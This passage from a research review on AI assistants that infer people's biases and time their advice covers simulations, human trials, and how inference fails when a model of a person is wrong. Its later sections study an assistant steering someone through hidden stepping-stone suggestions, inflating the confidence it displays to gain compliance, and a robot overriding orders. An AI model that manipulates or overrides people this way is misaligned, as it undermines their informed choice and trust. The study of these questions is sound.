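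The rate at which people accept an assistant's recommendations is easy to record and can be measured without knowing ω, but it does not always reflect improvements in the assistant's estimate of their tastes. In the day-trip simulations, acceptance was a reasonable guide for the first five interactions, rising as the assistant detected the habit and its estimate improved. Acceptance then stayed level from the fifth to the tenth interaction, although the estimate was still improving.

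Acceptance fell sharply after the tenth interaction because the trip was filling up and fewer of the remaining sites would improve it. The assistant had not become any worse at understanding the person. Once the trip reached twelve hours, the only possible change was to remove something, which people seldom wanted to do. De Peuter and Kaski checked this explanation by calculating how often the same people would have accepted random recommendations at each point. That rate also fell between the tenth and fifteenth interactions. A designer could check a real assistant the same way, by comparing how often people accept its recommendations with how often they would accept random ones at the same moment.

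People may also accept more recommendations even when the assistant understands them no better. At the first recommendation, people with the habit accepted significantly more often from the assistant that could change the trip than from the one that could only advise. Neither assistant had observed anything about the person yet, so the difference came from the sites that the assistant with control over the trip had already added to the route.

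### Simulated people who match the model

These experiments show that the inference and planning work when the model of the person is right, but they do not show that the response model fits real people. De Peuter and Kaski drew the simulated people from the same response model and prior probabilities that their assistant used, apart from the small difference in β₁ described earlier. They say that they did not test what happens when the response model is wrong, and that a perfect model of anything as complex as a person is unlikely.

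The main explanation for why advice succeeded also depends partly on this design. Bad recommendations did little harm in the day trip because the high β₂ made the simulated people good at rejecting them. Real people seem less reliable. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI contradicted a person who was right, the person switched to its wrong answer in 20 per cent of cases.

### Choosing when to advise real people

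Experiments on people have tested parts of this approach separately. Noti and Chen studied the timing of advice with 1,096 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant read about 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each one was to commit another crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. An algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases made its own estimates.

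The researchers trained a second program to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate. It learned from 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants. The algorithm had been closer to the truth than the participant in about a third of these cases. For each defendant, the program used the case description, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate. It showed the algorithm's estimate only when that seemed likely to be more accurate than the participant's.

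The score for each prediction was one minus the squared error. If a participant gave a defendant a 30 per cent risk of breaking the terms of release, and the defendant kept to them, the participant would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The last column counts only cases in which participants saw an estimate that differed from their own.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | How often they adopted it exactly |
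|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after making their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program judged that it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

No real assistant could achieve the result in the last row, because it requires knowing what the defendant went on to do, but it shows how much decisions could still improve with better timing. In 74 per cent of cases, the program chose correctly whether to show or withhold the estimate.

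The acceptance rate is also misleading here. Participants who received advice at random times were more than twice as likely to adopt each piece of advice as those who always received it, but they made worse predictions. They saw advice for only about a third of the defendants, so they adopted it in roughly 23 per cent of all cases, compared with 31 per cent for those who always saw it.

In the random group, people who happened to see more advice also tended to adopt less of it, with a modest correlation of −0.23. This is some evidence that frequent advice wears out people's attention, as Steyvers and Mayer assumed in their model. Noti and Chen call this pattern a scarcity effect, but they do not claim that it explains the whole difference between constant and selective advice.

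Constant advice also led participants to imitate the algorithm, which was a less visible drawback. The algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Participants without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5 per cent of their predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. With selective advice, the figure was 11.0 per cent, so people kept a skill that the algorithm lacked.

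Whether selective advice was better also depends on which mistakes matter most. If an estimate above 30 per cent counts as high risk, people with constant advice wrongly labelled 38 per cent of the harmless defendants as high risk, while people with selective advice did so for 23 per cent. But selective advice raised the share of risky defendants whom people labelled as low risk from 42 to 51 per cent. A judge who worried mainly about crimes by released defendants might prefer constant advice despite its lower average score. The experiment's scoring rule set a goal that participants might not have chosen, and the participants were not judges.

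Noti and Chen's program asks whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person. That is not quite the same as asking whether the person will decide better after seeing the algorithm's answer, since they may ignore it or use it badly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, estimate the second quantity directly. They define the value of showing some information about a case *x* as

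$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

where *r*₀ is the average person's chance of error without the information and *r*₁ is their chance of error with it. If 30 per cent of people misjudge an email unaided and 20 per cent misjudge it after seeing a program's verdict, the value is 0.10. Nobody can judge the same email for the first time twice, so the researchers compared different people who saw the same cases with and without help. They proved that the best policy, under a limit on how often it can show the information, is to choose the cases with the highest positive values.

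In records of earlier decisions, people sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones were right about 79 per cent of the time when working alone and 76 per cent when they always saw a program's verdict. Showing the verdict only where it seemed likely to help raised accuracy to about 81 per cent. A simpler policy of showing the verdict on the hardest cases never did better than showing nothing, since the verdict does not always make a hard case easier.

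Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the policy on 545 new participants, who each classified 20 emails or 20 blurred pictures. The policy decided when to show some participants the program's answer, and the others chose when to ask for it. On the pictures, participants were right 80 per cent of the time when the policy decided and 77 per cent when they chose for themselves, a significant difference. On the emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent, which is no real difference. The trials had no group without help, so they did not measure whether advice was better than none.

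On the same set of emails, people agreed with the program's verdict 96 per cent of the time when they had requested it and 85 per cent when it appeared unrequested. If they had always adopted the verdicts that the policy showed them, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time instead of 82. Part of the gap in agreement may arise because people who ask for help with an email are probably the ones who feel unsure about it. Still, a trip planner that makes a suggestion every round is giving advice that nobody requested, and people may refuse it more often for that reason alone.

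### Choosing what to advise real people

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested advice on tasks where each decision affects later ones. Participants managed a virtual kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and had to prepare four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating. The workers had different skills, so it was sometimes better to leave one idle than to give them a job they did slowly.

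The researchers recorded earlier players and searched for the single short rule that would have helped them most. For every recorded decision, their algorithm compared the Q-value of the player's action with the Q-value of the action the rule recommended, then chose the rule with the largest average improvement. One group of new players saw this rule as a tip. Others saw the tip that experienced players most often recommended, a tip that copied frequent moves from perfect play whether or not they mattered, or no tip.

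In the standard game, which had 1,317 participants, players given the algorithm's tip finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average. Of these players, 35 per cent achieved the best possible result of 20 steps, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups.

A second version, with 1,011 participants, removed the chef after two rounds. The best plan then took 34 steps and required the server, who cooked slowly, to cook twice. Players told to have the server cook twice averaged 37.1 steps in the final round, and 19 per cent of them found the best plan, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in every other group. Players given the tip copied from perfect play did worse than those given no tip, because that tip, though part of the best plan, concerned moves near the end that made little difference.

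Players followed the experienced players' tip, to have the server cook once, more often than they followed the better tip. But players who got no tip had the server cook once about as often, so the high rate of compliance mostly reflected what people would have done anyway. Without that comparison group, the weaker tip would have looked more persuasive than the better one.

The better tip contradicted what players had just learned, which was to keep the server away from the cooking. Some ignored it until after a poor round, and the share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds. No group knew where its tip came from, so distrust of algorithms cannot explain the early refusals. Players who received the algorithm's tip also discovered other parts of the best plan on their own.

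This seems to conflict with *When Suboptimal Rules*, which found that weaker but more intuitive advice could help people more. The results probably differ because the kitchen players had several rounds to test the advice. Someone planning a single day trip has no such chance, so an adviser may have more reason to recommend something the person will accept immediately.

The kitchen algorithm valued each move as if the player would play perfectly afterwards. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, replaced this assumption with a prediction of how the person would actually continue. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict both a player's next move and the eventual result, given the player's rating. The benefit of making move *a* for a player in position *s* is then

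$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) - V_H(s)$$

*V*_H is the player's expected result if they carry on alone from this position. *Q*_H is their expected result if the assistant makes move *a* and the player then carries on alone. If the assistant may step in only once in a game, the best time is when Δ is largest. The assistant's move can differ from the one a strong chess program would play, because a brilliant attack is of little use to somebody who will lose track of it two moves later. Likewise, in the earlier two-decision example, the risky move suited only a person who would also choose well at the second decision.

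In simulations, these moves helped players of every skill level more than the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, as long as the assistant stepped in only occasionally. In an experiment with 20 human players and 600 games, the assistance significantly improved the results of weak and middling players, and for strong players it did as well as Stockfish's moves. The sample was small, however, and the method treats all players with the same rating as alike. In its formal model, the assistant also replaces the player's move, so the player can't refuse it.

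### Predicting refusals in a warehouse

The strongest evidence from a real workplace comes from the Alibaba warehouses mentioned earlier. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. They distinguish cases where the packer had information the software lacked and a better solution from cases where the packer could not, or preferred not to, follow a complicated packing plan exactly.

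The trial concerned packers who switched to a larger box than the software recommended, not the smaller-box overrides described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the original software or to the version that anticipated these switches. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, in addition to the 4.5 per cent saving in packing time.

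The first result would mean little alone, since any adviser can reduce refusals by recommending what people were already going to do. The time saved is better evidence because Sun and colleagues measured it separately from compliance, but it still measures the company's goal, not the packer's. A full account would also weigh the time saved against the cost of any extra cardboard and the lorry space that larger boxes take up.

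### Advice based on a bias inferred from the person

All these trials used models built from many people's decisions. Noti and Chen's program used each participant's first estimate, and the chess model used each player's rating, but neither inferred an individual's bias from their responses. The researchers also knew the participants' goals in advance or had set them. The trials support adapting advice to how people behave, but they did not test whether an assistant can work out a stranger's goals and biases while helping them.

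A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to October 2026 found no trial in which an assistant inferred a real person's biases during a task and used them to choose its advice. Some related work comes close. Giacchetta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bhatt and others on learning which kind of decision support suits each person as they use it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) cites a study of how AI could detect and balance anchoring across a sequence of decisions.

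Such a trial would have to be large. In Noti and Chen's experiment, selective advice raised the average score by 0.062 over no advice. If inferring the bias accounted for a sixth of that benefit, as it did in the stock simulations, it would raise the score by about 0.010. Participants' average scores in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With the same spread, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between inferring a bias and assuming one. Having each person try both assistants would reduce that number, but what people learned from the first might then affect their decisions with the second.

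## When the model of the person is wrong

De Peuter and Kaski's simulated day-trippers could refuse a museum for only a few reasons, and the assistant's model included all of them. A real person may have a reason that the designer never considered. Suppose somebody with a bad knee turns down three distant art museums in a row. They love art and have thought about each museum, but the walk would hurt. The assistant already knows that they love art, and its model allows for two kinds of art lover. Those with the 500-metre habit refuse a distant museum with probability 0.95, and those without it refuse with probability 0.1. If the assistant starts with even odds, the odds in favour of the habit after three refusals are

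$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.1}\right)^3 \approx 857 \text{ to } 1$$

The assistant is now almost certain of something false, and nothing in its records looks wrong. Under its model, the three refusals had a combined probability of 43 per cent, so they were not surprising.

A designer who thinks of bad knees can add a third explanation, that walking is painful for this person. Suppose it has a prior probability of 0.1, the other two have 0.45 each, and it predicts each refusal with probability 0.95, as the habit does. After three refusals, the probability of the habit is about 0.82 and that of painful walking is about 0.18. Further refusals can't separate the two, because both explanations predict every refusal equally well. The habit stays 4.5 times as likely only because of the prior probabilities the designer chose.

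An 18 per cent chance that the person has a bad knee may not change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant can add the museum to the trip without asking, which would gain 0.08 for a person with the habit and lose 0.10 for a person with a bad knee. Adding the museum still gains 0.047 on average. The assistant would leave it out only if the loss for a person with a bad knee exceeded 0.36.

A better response is to recommend something that the two kinds of person would treat differently, such as a museum 600 metres away with a tram to its door. Suppose a person with a bad knee accepts this nine times in ten, and a person with the habit, who doesn't consider anything that far away, accepts it one time in twenty. If the person accepts, the probability of the bad knee rises from 18 to 80 per cent, and if they refuse, the probability of the habit rises to 98 per cent.

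The opposite mistake is to treat a bias as a preference. If an assistant mistakes the person's habit for a bad knee, it will stop mentioning distant museums, and the person will miss one they would have enjoyed. That loss is usually smaller than the harm from pressing someone to take a painful walk.

### Which errors the inference tolerates

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about a person still lead to correct conclusions when the observer knows the person's whole policy. Their weaker standard for a correct conclusion requires the inferred reward to have the same best plans as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank every possible plan correctly. The table gives their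 results for an observer who assumes the person follows the softmax rule with true Q-values.

| What the observer has wrong | Same best plans? | Same ranking of all plans? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice precision | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, although the best action is always the person's most likely one | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The person's most likely action is sometimes not the best one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
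| The discount rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The effects of actions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no protection against any of these errors.

The third row contains the biases that matter most to an assistant giving advice. The pessimistic baker makes two boxes of croissants 87 per cent of the time, although four would earn more. The person with the 500-metre habit never picks the distant museum, however good it is. The ranking also matters to an adviser because the best plan is sometimes bad advice for a person who will follow only part of it, and the assistant then has to compare the second-best plans.

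The result for choice precision fits De Peuter and Kaski's finding that assuming the same β₁ for everyone did no harm. But the result holds for an observer with unlimited data. If an assistant starts from a prior and sees only a few choices, a wrong precision changes how quickly the evidence outweighs that prior, which can change the assistant's conclusions.

These guarantees give little information about the size of an error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a slightly wrong model can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. In problems where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to fire an engine, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes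 the person's probabilities only at the exact actions the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and the construction does not carry over directly to a day trip, where the person picks from a list.

Their second result is more encouraging. Under one further condition, the average error in the inferred parameters ω̃ has a limit proportional to the error in the model:

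$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde{\omega}-\omega\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi})\right]$$

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities π̂ are from the person's real ones π. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant *c* measures how strongly the person's choices depend on their reward. For example, if the model gives refusal a probability of 30 per cent and the true figure is 40 per cent, the divergence is about 0.023. If *c* is 1, the typical error in the parameters is at most about 0.21. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

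The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. It also requires every reward parameter to affect the person's choices, which the 500-metre habit prevents. If every tram museum is out of range at the start of the trip, the person's first choice is the same whether they love or hate trams. The guarantee therefore does not cover the bias the day-trip assistant was built to handle.

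Hong and colleagues tested their prediction with simulated people who had false beliefs about the effects of their actions or cared too much about immediate rewards. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then inferred the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position. This is good evidence that better models help, although the researchers had to infer only one number and modeled a blend of ten players rather than one person.

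In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate later objected to this way of measuring error, because two sets of reward parameters can be close together and still rank plans in opposite orders. For example, a person who slightly prefers art to trams and one who slightly prefers trams to art have similar parameters and make similar choices. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance from zero to one that depends on how the rewards rank plans. They proved that, by this measure, no model in which choices vary smoothly with reward can guarantee a small error, however slightly the real behaviour differs from the predicted behaviour.

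A small error in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred preference, which matters most when a person cares a lot but chooses carelessly. Their choices can look as random as those of a person who barely prefers art and would lose little by seeing trams. Somebody who picks art 51 per cent of the time values it more than trams by 0.02 if their precision is 2, and by 0.4 if their precision is 0.1.

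The 2024 paper also covers a discount rate that is slightly wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes a rate of 0.90, and one reward function that fits the person's choices includes a penalty of 900 for starting an activity and a benefit of 1,000 one step later. At 0.90 these cancel, so they don't affect the predicted choices and the assistant can't rule them out from the data. If the true rate is 0.91, the same pair is worth 10, which could outweigh everything else the person wants.

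The day-trip assistant avoids this problem because its family of rewards contains only topics and prices, so no such pair can arise. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but they warn that the restricted family must still contain the true reward. The assistant's family protects it from a slightly wrong discount rate, but fails to meet this condition because it leaves out the bad knee.

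Mistaking the kind of bias a person has can harm inferences about what they want more than the bias itself does. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, treating every biased person as merely noisy harmed the inference far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person in a maze walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a better one. An observer who assumes the person is merely noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

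### People who change

De Peuter and Kaski's response model describes a fixed policy, so the assistant gives early choices as much weight as recent ones and is slow to notice a change. Suppose an art lover refuses ten distant museums because of the 500-metre habit, then sees a friend's photographs of one and starts to consider places further away. Under the probabilities in the bad-knee example, each refusal multiplies the odds of the habit by 9.5, and each acceptance divides them by 18. The assistant needs eight acceptances before its estimated probability of the habit falls below one half.

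A designer can fix this by letting the hidden facts change. If the model gives the habit a 5 per cent chance of appearing or disappearing between rounds, a long run of refusals raises its probability to no more than about 99.4 per cent. One acceptance then lowers it to 49 per cent, and a second to 5 per cent. But a person who still has the habit and accepts one museum on a whim will also seem to have changed. The right rate depends on which fact is changing, since a person's taste in art probably lasts through an afternoon but their knowledge of an unfamiliar city changes within an hour.

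Learning can look like a bias that fades, since a beginner makes mistakes that an experienced person would not. Hong and colleagues simulated this in Lunar Lander with partly trained players. The observer assumed near-perfect play, and its error grew gradually the further the learner's play was from that standard, so a person who is nearly competent may not need a special model. However, each simulated learner stayed at one stage of training, whereas a real beginner improves while the assistant is watching.

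### Language models as models of people

A designer who asks a language model what the person is likely to do, instead of building a response model, may get predictions that overstate how rational the person is. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with a large dataset of human decisions. They asked models including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 to predict people's choices and to simulate people. In both cases the models overestimated people's rationality. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions resemble people's expectations of each other more than people's actual behaviour.

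An assistant with this fault would tend to mistake biases for preferences. If it assumes bakers plan sensibly, it will attribute the pessimist's two boxes of croissants to a strong dislike of waste, and base its advice on that.

The models in that study are now old, and a non-exhaustive search up to October 2026 found no repeat of the test on models released in 2026. The closest evidence is about the choices newer models make themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the risky choices of leading reasoning models were fairly close to those of a perfectly rational agent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reported that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. Results were more mixed in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bini and colleagues (2026), where the more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but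 often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

Other work suggests that "too rational" is too simple a description. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. Some descriptions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when it was a treat, although the products were the same. A theory of human choice predicts that people in the mood for a treat care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. No people took part, so the study compared the models with the theory and not with human participants.

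A model's own choices are also weak evidence of what it expects from others, since a good chess player can often predict a beginner's blunder. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. Older models played the part of human participants in experiments on managing stock and forecasting demand, and on average they made better decisions than the people had. But in one forecasting task, whether they did better depended on how stable demand was. When demand was stable, the best forecast ignored the latest sales figure, and people moved 59 per cent of the way towards it. When demand was unstable, the best forecast moved 94 per cent of the way, and people moved 89 per cent. Every model reacted less than people did, so it was closer to the best forecast in the first case and further from it in the second.

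A designer therefore can't correct a language model by making all its predictions less rational. It is safer to collect some real responses to advice on the specific task and compare the predictions with them.

### When people accept bad advice

One of De Peuter and Kaski's two arguments for advising is that "bad advice can be swiftly rejected". If that is true, an error in the assistant's model takes only a moment of the person's attention. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people reject wrong advice from a language model.

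Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation showed how much they had come to rely on it. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

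People tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A good record could also make them easier to mislead. In the first experiment, people who had received four correct arguments were then persuaded of false answers more often than chance would explain, although only 24 of the 123 participants were in that position.

Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions, which people in a trial run answered correctly only 47 per cent of the time. Someone deciding whether they like art has better grounds for refusing advice than someone answering those questions. The assistants also argued for their answers, which persuaded people much more than a plain hint did. The trip planner's "have you considered the museum?" is closer to a hint. But the day-tripper gets no feedback on the advice until they reach the museum, and by then they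 have bought the ticket. They would also struggle to reject wrong advice about something they can't check, such as how long the queue will be.

The benefit of advising on a weak guess disappears if people accept bad advice too often. Take the earlier museum that adds 0.08 for a person who likes art and subtracts 0.05 for anyone else, with a 30 per cent chance that the person likes art. Write *g* for the chance that the person accepts the museum when it is good for them and *b* for the chance when it is bad. Recommending it then gains, on average,

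$$0.3 \times 0.08\,g - 0.7 \times 0.05\,b = 0.024\,g - 0.035\,b$$

The gain from the recommendation is positive only if *b* is less than about 69 per cent of *g*. In Berger and colleagues' data, the rates are 34 per cent for right advice (*g*) and 20 per cent for wrong advice (*b*), so the gain is only 0.001, compared with 0.024 for a person who judges perfectly.

A mistaken recommendation that the person accepts also misleads the assistant. Suppose that, in its response model, art lovers accept the museum nine times in ten and others one time in ten. An acceptance then raises the probability that the person likes art from 30 to 79 per cent. At the rates of Berger and colleagues, it should rise only to 42 per cent. The assistant will recommend more art, and the person may accept some of that too. The model will then seem to be working well, but a high acceptance rate doesn't rule out this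 error, because the error itself produces acceptances. What the person does later is better evidence, such as whether they remove the museum from the trip or leave it after ten minutes.

### When to defer

If its model of the person may be wrong, the assistant needs a rule for when to trust the person over its own inference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may disobey a person's orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates the person's reward from their orders, then does whatever seems best under that estimate.

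If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

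For the trip planner, this means including preferences about walking, stairs, crowds and noise, even if most people don't mind them. This advice has a drawback that did not arise in the robot simulations, where the people made random mistakes and had no systematic bias. Each extra preference is another possible explanation for a refusal, so the assistant will take longer to identify a real habit, or may never identify it. It will err towards assuming that the person had a reason, which is usually the safer mistake.

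Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. It then checks, for each one, whether a reward estimated from that order alone would lead it to do what was ordered. A best-fitting estimate should nearly always agree with the single order it came from, unless no reward in the model could make that order the best choice. If agreement is well below 100 per cent, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

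The trip planner could use a similar test. Suppose a person removes a free gallery from a half-empty day, and later removes a free museum. In De Peuter and Kaski's reward family, removing a free site when there is time to spare can never improve the trip, whatever the person's tastes. Repeated removals therefore suggest that the reward family leaves something out. Perhaps both buildings have a lot of stairs. But the test would not flag the three refusals by the person with the bad knee, because the 500-metre habit explains them.

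### Checks during use

The simplest check is to record the predicted probability of each response before the person gives it, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the assistant gives each of eight recommendations a 20 per cent chance of refusal and the person refuses five, the model is probably wrong, because five or more refusals would occur only about 1 per cent of the time if it were right. The predictions have to come first because a flexible model can fit almost any choices afterwards. A designer with many users can also pool their records and check whether people refused about one in five of the recommendations that were given a 20 per cent chance of refusal.

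The assistant should also predict responses to different kinds of recommendation. A model that has learned from a person's refusals to visit distant museums will predict the next such refusal well, whether the person refuses out of habit or because of a bad knee. Predicting the response to a museum with a tram to the door is a much harder test, because the response may depend on which cause is the real one.

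Another check is to give some prior probability to "none of these", a vague explanation that makes acceptance and refusal equally likely every time. Its probability falls when a specific explanation predicts the person's responses well, and rises when none does. The earlier assistant, whose sample left out people who like art and have the habit, gave a probability of 2.5 per cent to one refusal of a distant museum followed by three acceptances of nearby galleries. "None of these" gives those four responses a probability of 6.25 per cent. If "none of these" starts at 10 per cent, the four responses raise it to 22 per cent, and a second refusal of a distant museum raises it to 54 per cent. By then, the assistant should stop relying on what it has inferred about the person.

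This check would not have helped the person with the bad knee either. Three refusals have a probability of 12.5 per cent under "none of these" and 86 per cent under the habit, so they favour the habit over the vague explanation. When a wrong explanation predicts the person's choices well, the assistant has to vary its recommendations or ask. "Would you go if a tram took you to the door?" is a better question than "is it too far?", and takes the person a few seconds to answer. An open question, such as "is there something I should know about these places?", can also reveal a closed museum or another fact that the designer left out of the model.

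If predictions keep failing and the answers don't explain why, the assistant should defer. When an assistant only advises, the person already makes the final decision, so deferring has to mean something more. The assistant can stop changing the trip directly, stop repeating the kinds of recommendation that the person has refused, and plan as if those refusals were right. The designer should set the threshold for deferring beforehand, because an assistant that is already 99 per cent sure that the person is biased will otherwise treat each refusal as further proof.

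## Adapting to a bias without manipulating the person

An assistant that has understood a person correctly still has to decide how to use what it knows. Suppose our day-tripper loves art and has the 500-metre habit, and the best art museum in the city is 1,300 metres from their route. The assistant expects a direct recommendation to fail, so it first recommends a small chapel 450 metres away, then a courtyard 450 metres beyond that. The person accepts both. The museum is now only 400 metres from the route, and they accept that too.

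The assistant didn't lie, and the person could have refused at every step. But they never learned that the chapel and the courtyard were there to bring the museum within range.

De Peuter and Kaski do not report a chain like this, but their planner could find a short one without anybody programming it to. It looks two recommendations ahead, far enough to find one stepping stone and then a museum. A planner that looked further ahead would handle problems like the boat tour better, but it could also find longer chains.

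### The alternatives to a hidden chain

Even when the chain works, it takes time the person could have spent at a more interesting site. Suppose the chapel and the courtyard take 15 minutes each and the person is half interested in each. Together they add 0.021 to the trip's value, but the same half hour at a site that fully interested the person would add 0.042. The museum adds 0.083, so after subtracting the 0.021 lost on the way, reaching it through the chain is worth only about 0.062.

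The assistant has at least four other options. Their effects depend on whether the person has the habit or a good reason to avoid long walks, such as a bad knee.

| What the assistant does | Person with the habit | Person with a bad knee |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the chain without explaining it | Reaches the museum, after two stops they hardly wanted | Agrees to three short walks that add up to a painful one |
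| Explains how far the museum is and why it may be worth the walk | May reconsider | Can refuse again, knowing the distance |
| Asks whether distance matters | May notice the habit, or may just say "it's too far" | Can mention the knee |
| Recommends only stops within 500 metres | Never hears about the museum | Gets suitable advice, though for the wrong reason |
| Accepts the refusal and leaves the museum on the list | Can return to it later | Loses nothing |

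Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that the person has the habit, and thinks that if not, they have a bad knee and the long walk would leave them 0.10 worse off. If the chain always works, using it leaves the person about 0.03 better off on average. If the assistant explains instead, people with bad knees will refuse and lose nothing. Explaining does better on average as long as it persuades more than about 45 per cent of people with the habit.

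This calculation ignores how people feel about being steered. De Peuter and Kaski's reward family for the day trip includes only topics and prices, so their planner would rate a hidden chain of suggestions the same as an open one if both led to the same trip. But the assistant could easily say that the chapel and the courtyard are on the way to an art museum the person might like, which would make the chain an ordinary route suggestion. If the chain works only while the person doesn't know its purpose, they probably wouldn't have agreed to it.

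### Changing how confident the advice looks

An assistant can also work around a bias by changing how it presents its advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether people would make better use of an AI's advice if the AI appeared more confident than it should.

Their participants answered 32 two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale, further from the middle the more confident they were. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. Depending on the task, they identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment or a person's income level. The advice was right about 80 per cent of the time, and participants knew this. It came from the average answers of earlier participants, not from a real AI model.

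People changed their answers about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether somebody would change their answer and another to predict by how much. They used these predictions to choose a new display. If *A* is the original confidence expressed as log-odds, the displayed confidence is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

Here α and β set how much the display exaggerates the confidence of the advice, without changing the recommended answer. If both are 1, for example, advice with 60 per cent confidence is shown with 80 per cent confidence. These symbols are different from the α used for acceptance probability and the β used for choice precision.

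The researchers then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated display on nearly all the tasks. British participants did two of the tasks, and the exaggerated display raised their final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant.

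Exaggeration helped because the advice was usually better than the participants' own judgement. Without advice, they were right between 64 and 73 per cent of the time. Exaggerating confidence can do harm when the advice is wrong. The researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to move their pointers after seeing advice that was confident but wrong.

A further test with 100 people suggests that the display worked mainly by making the advice more forceful. Showing the same high confidence for every painting improved accuracy about as much as the tuned display, even though it gave no information about which answers were doubtful.

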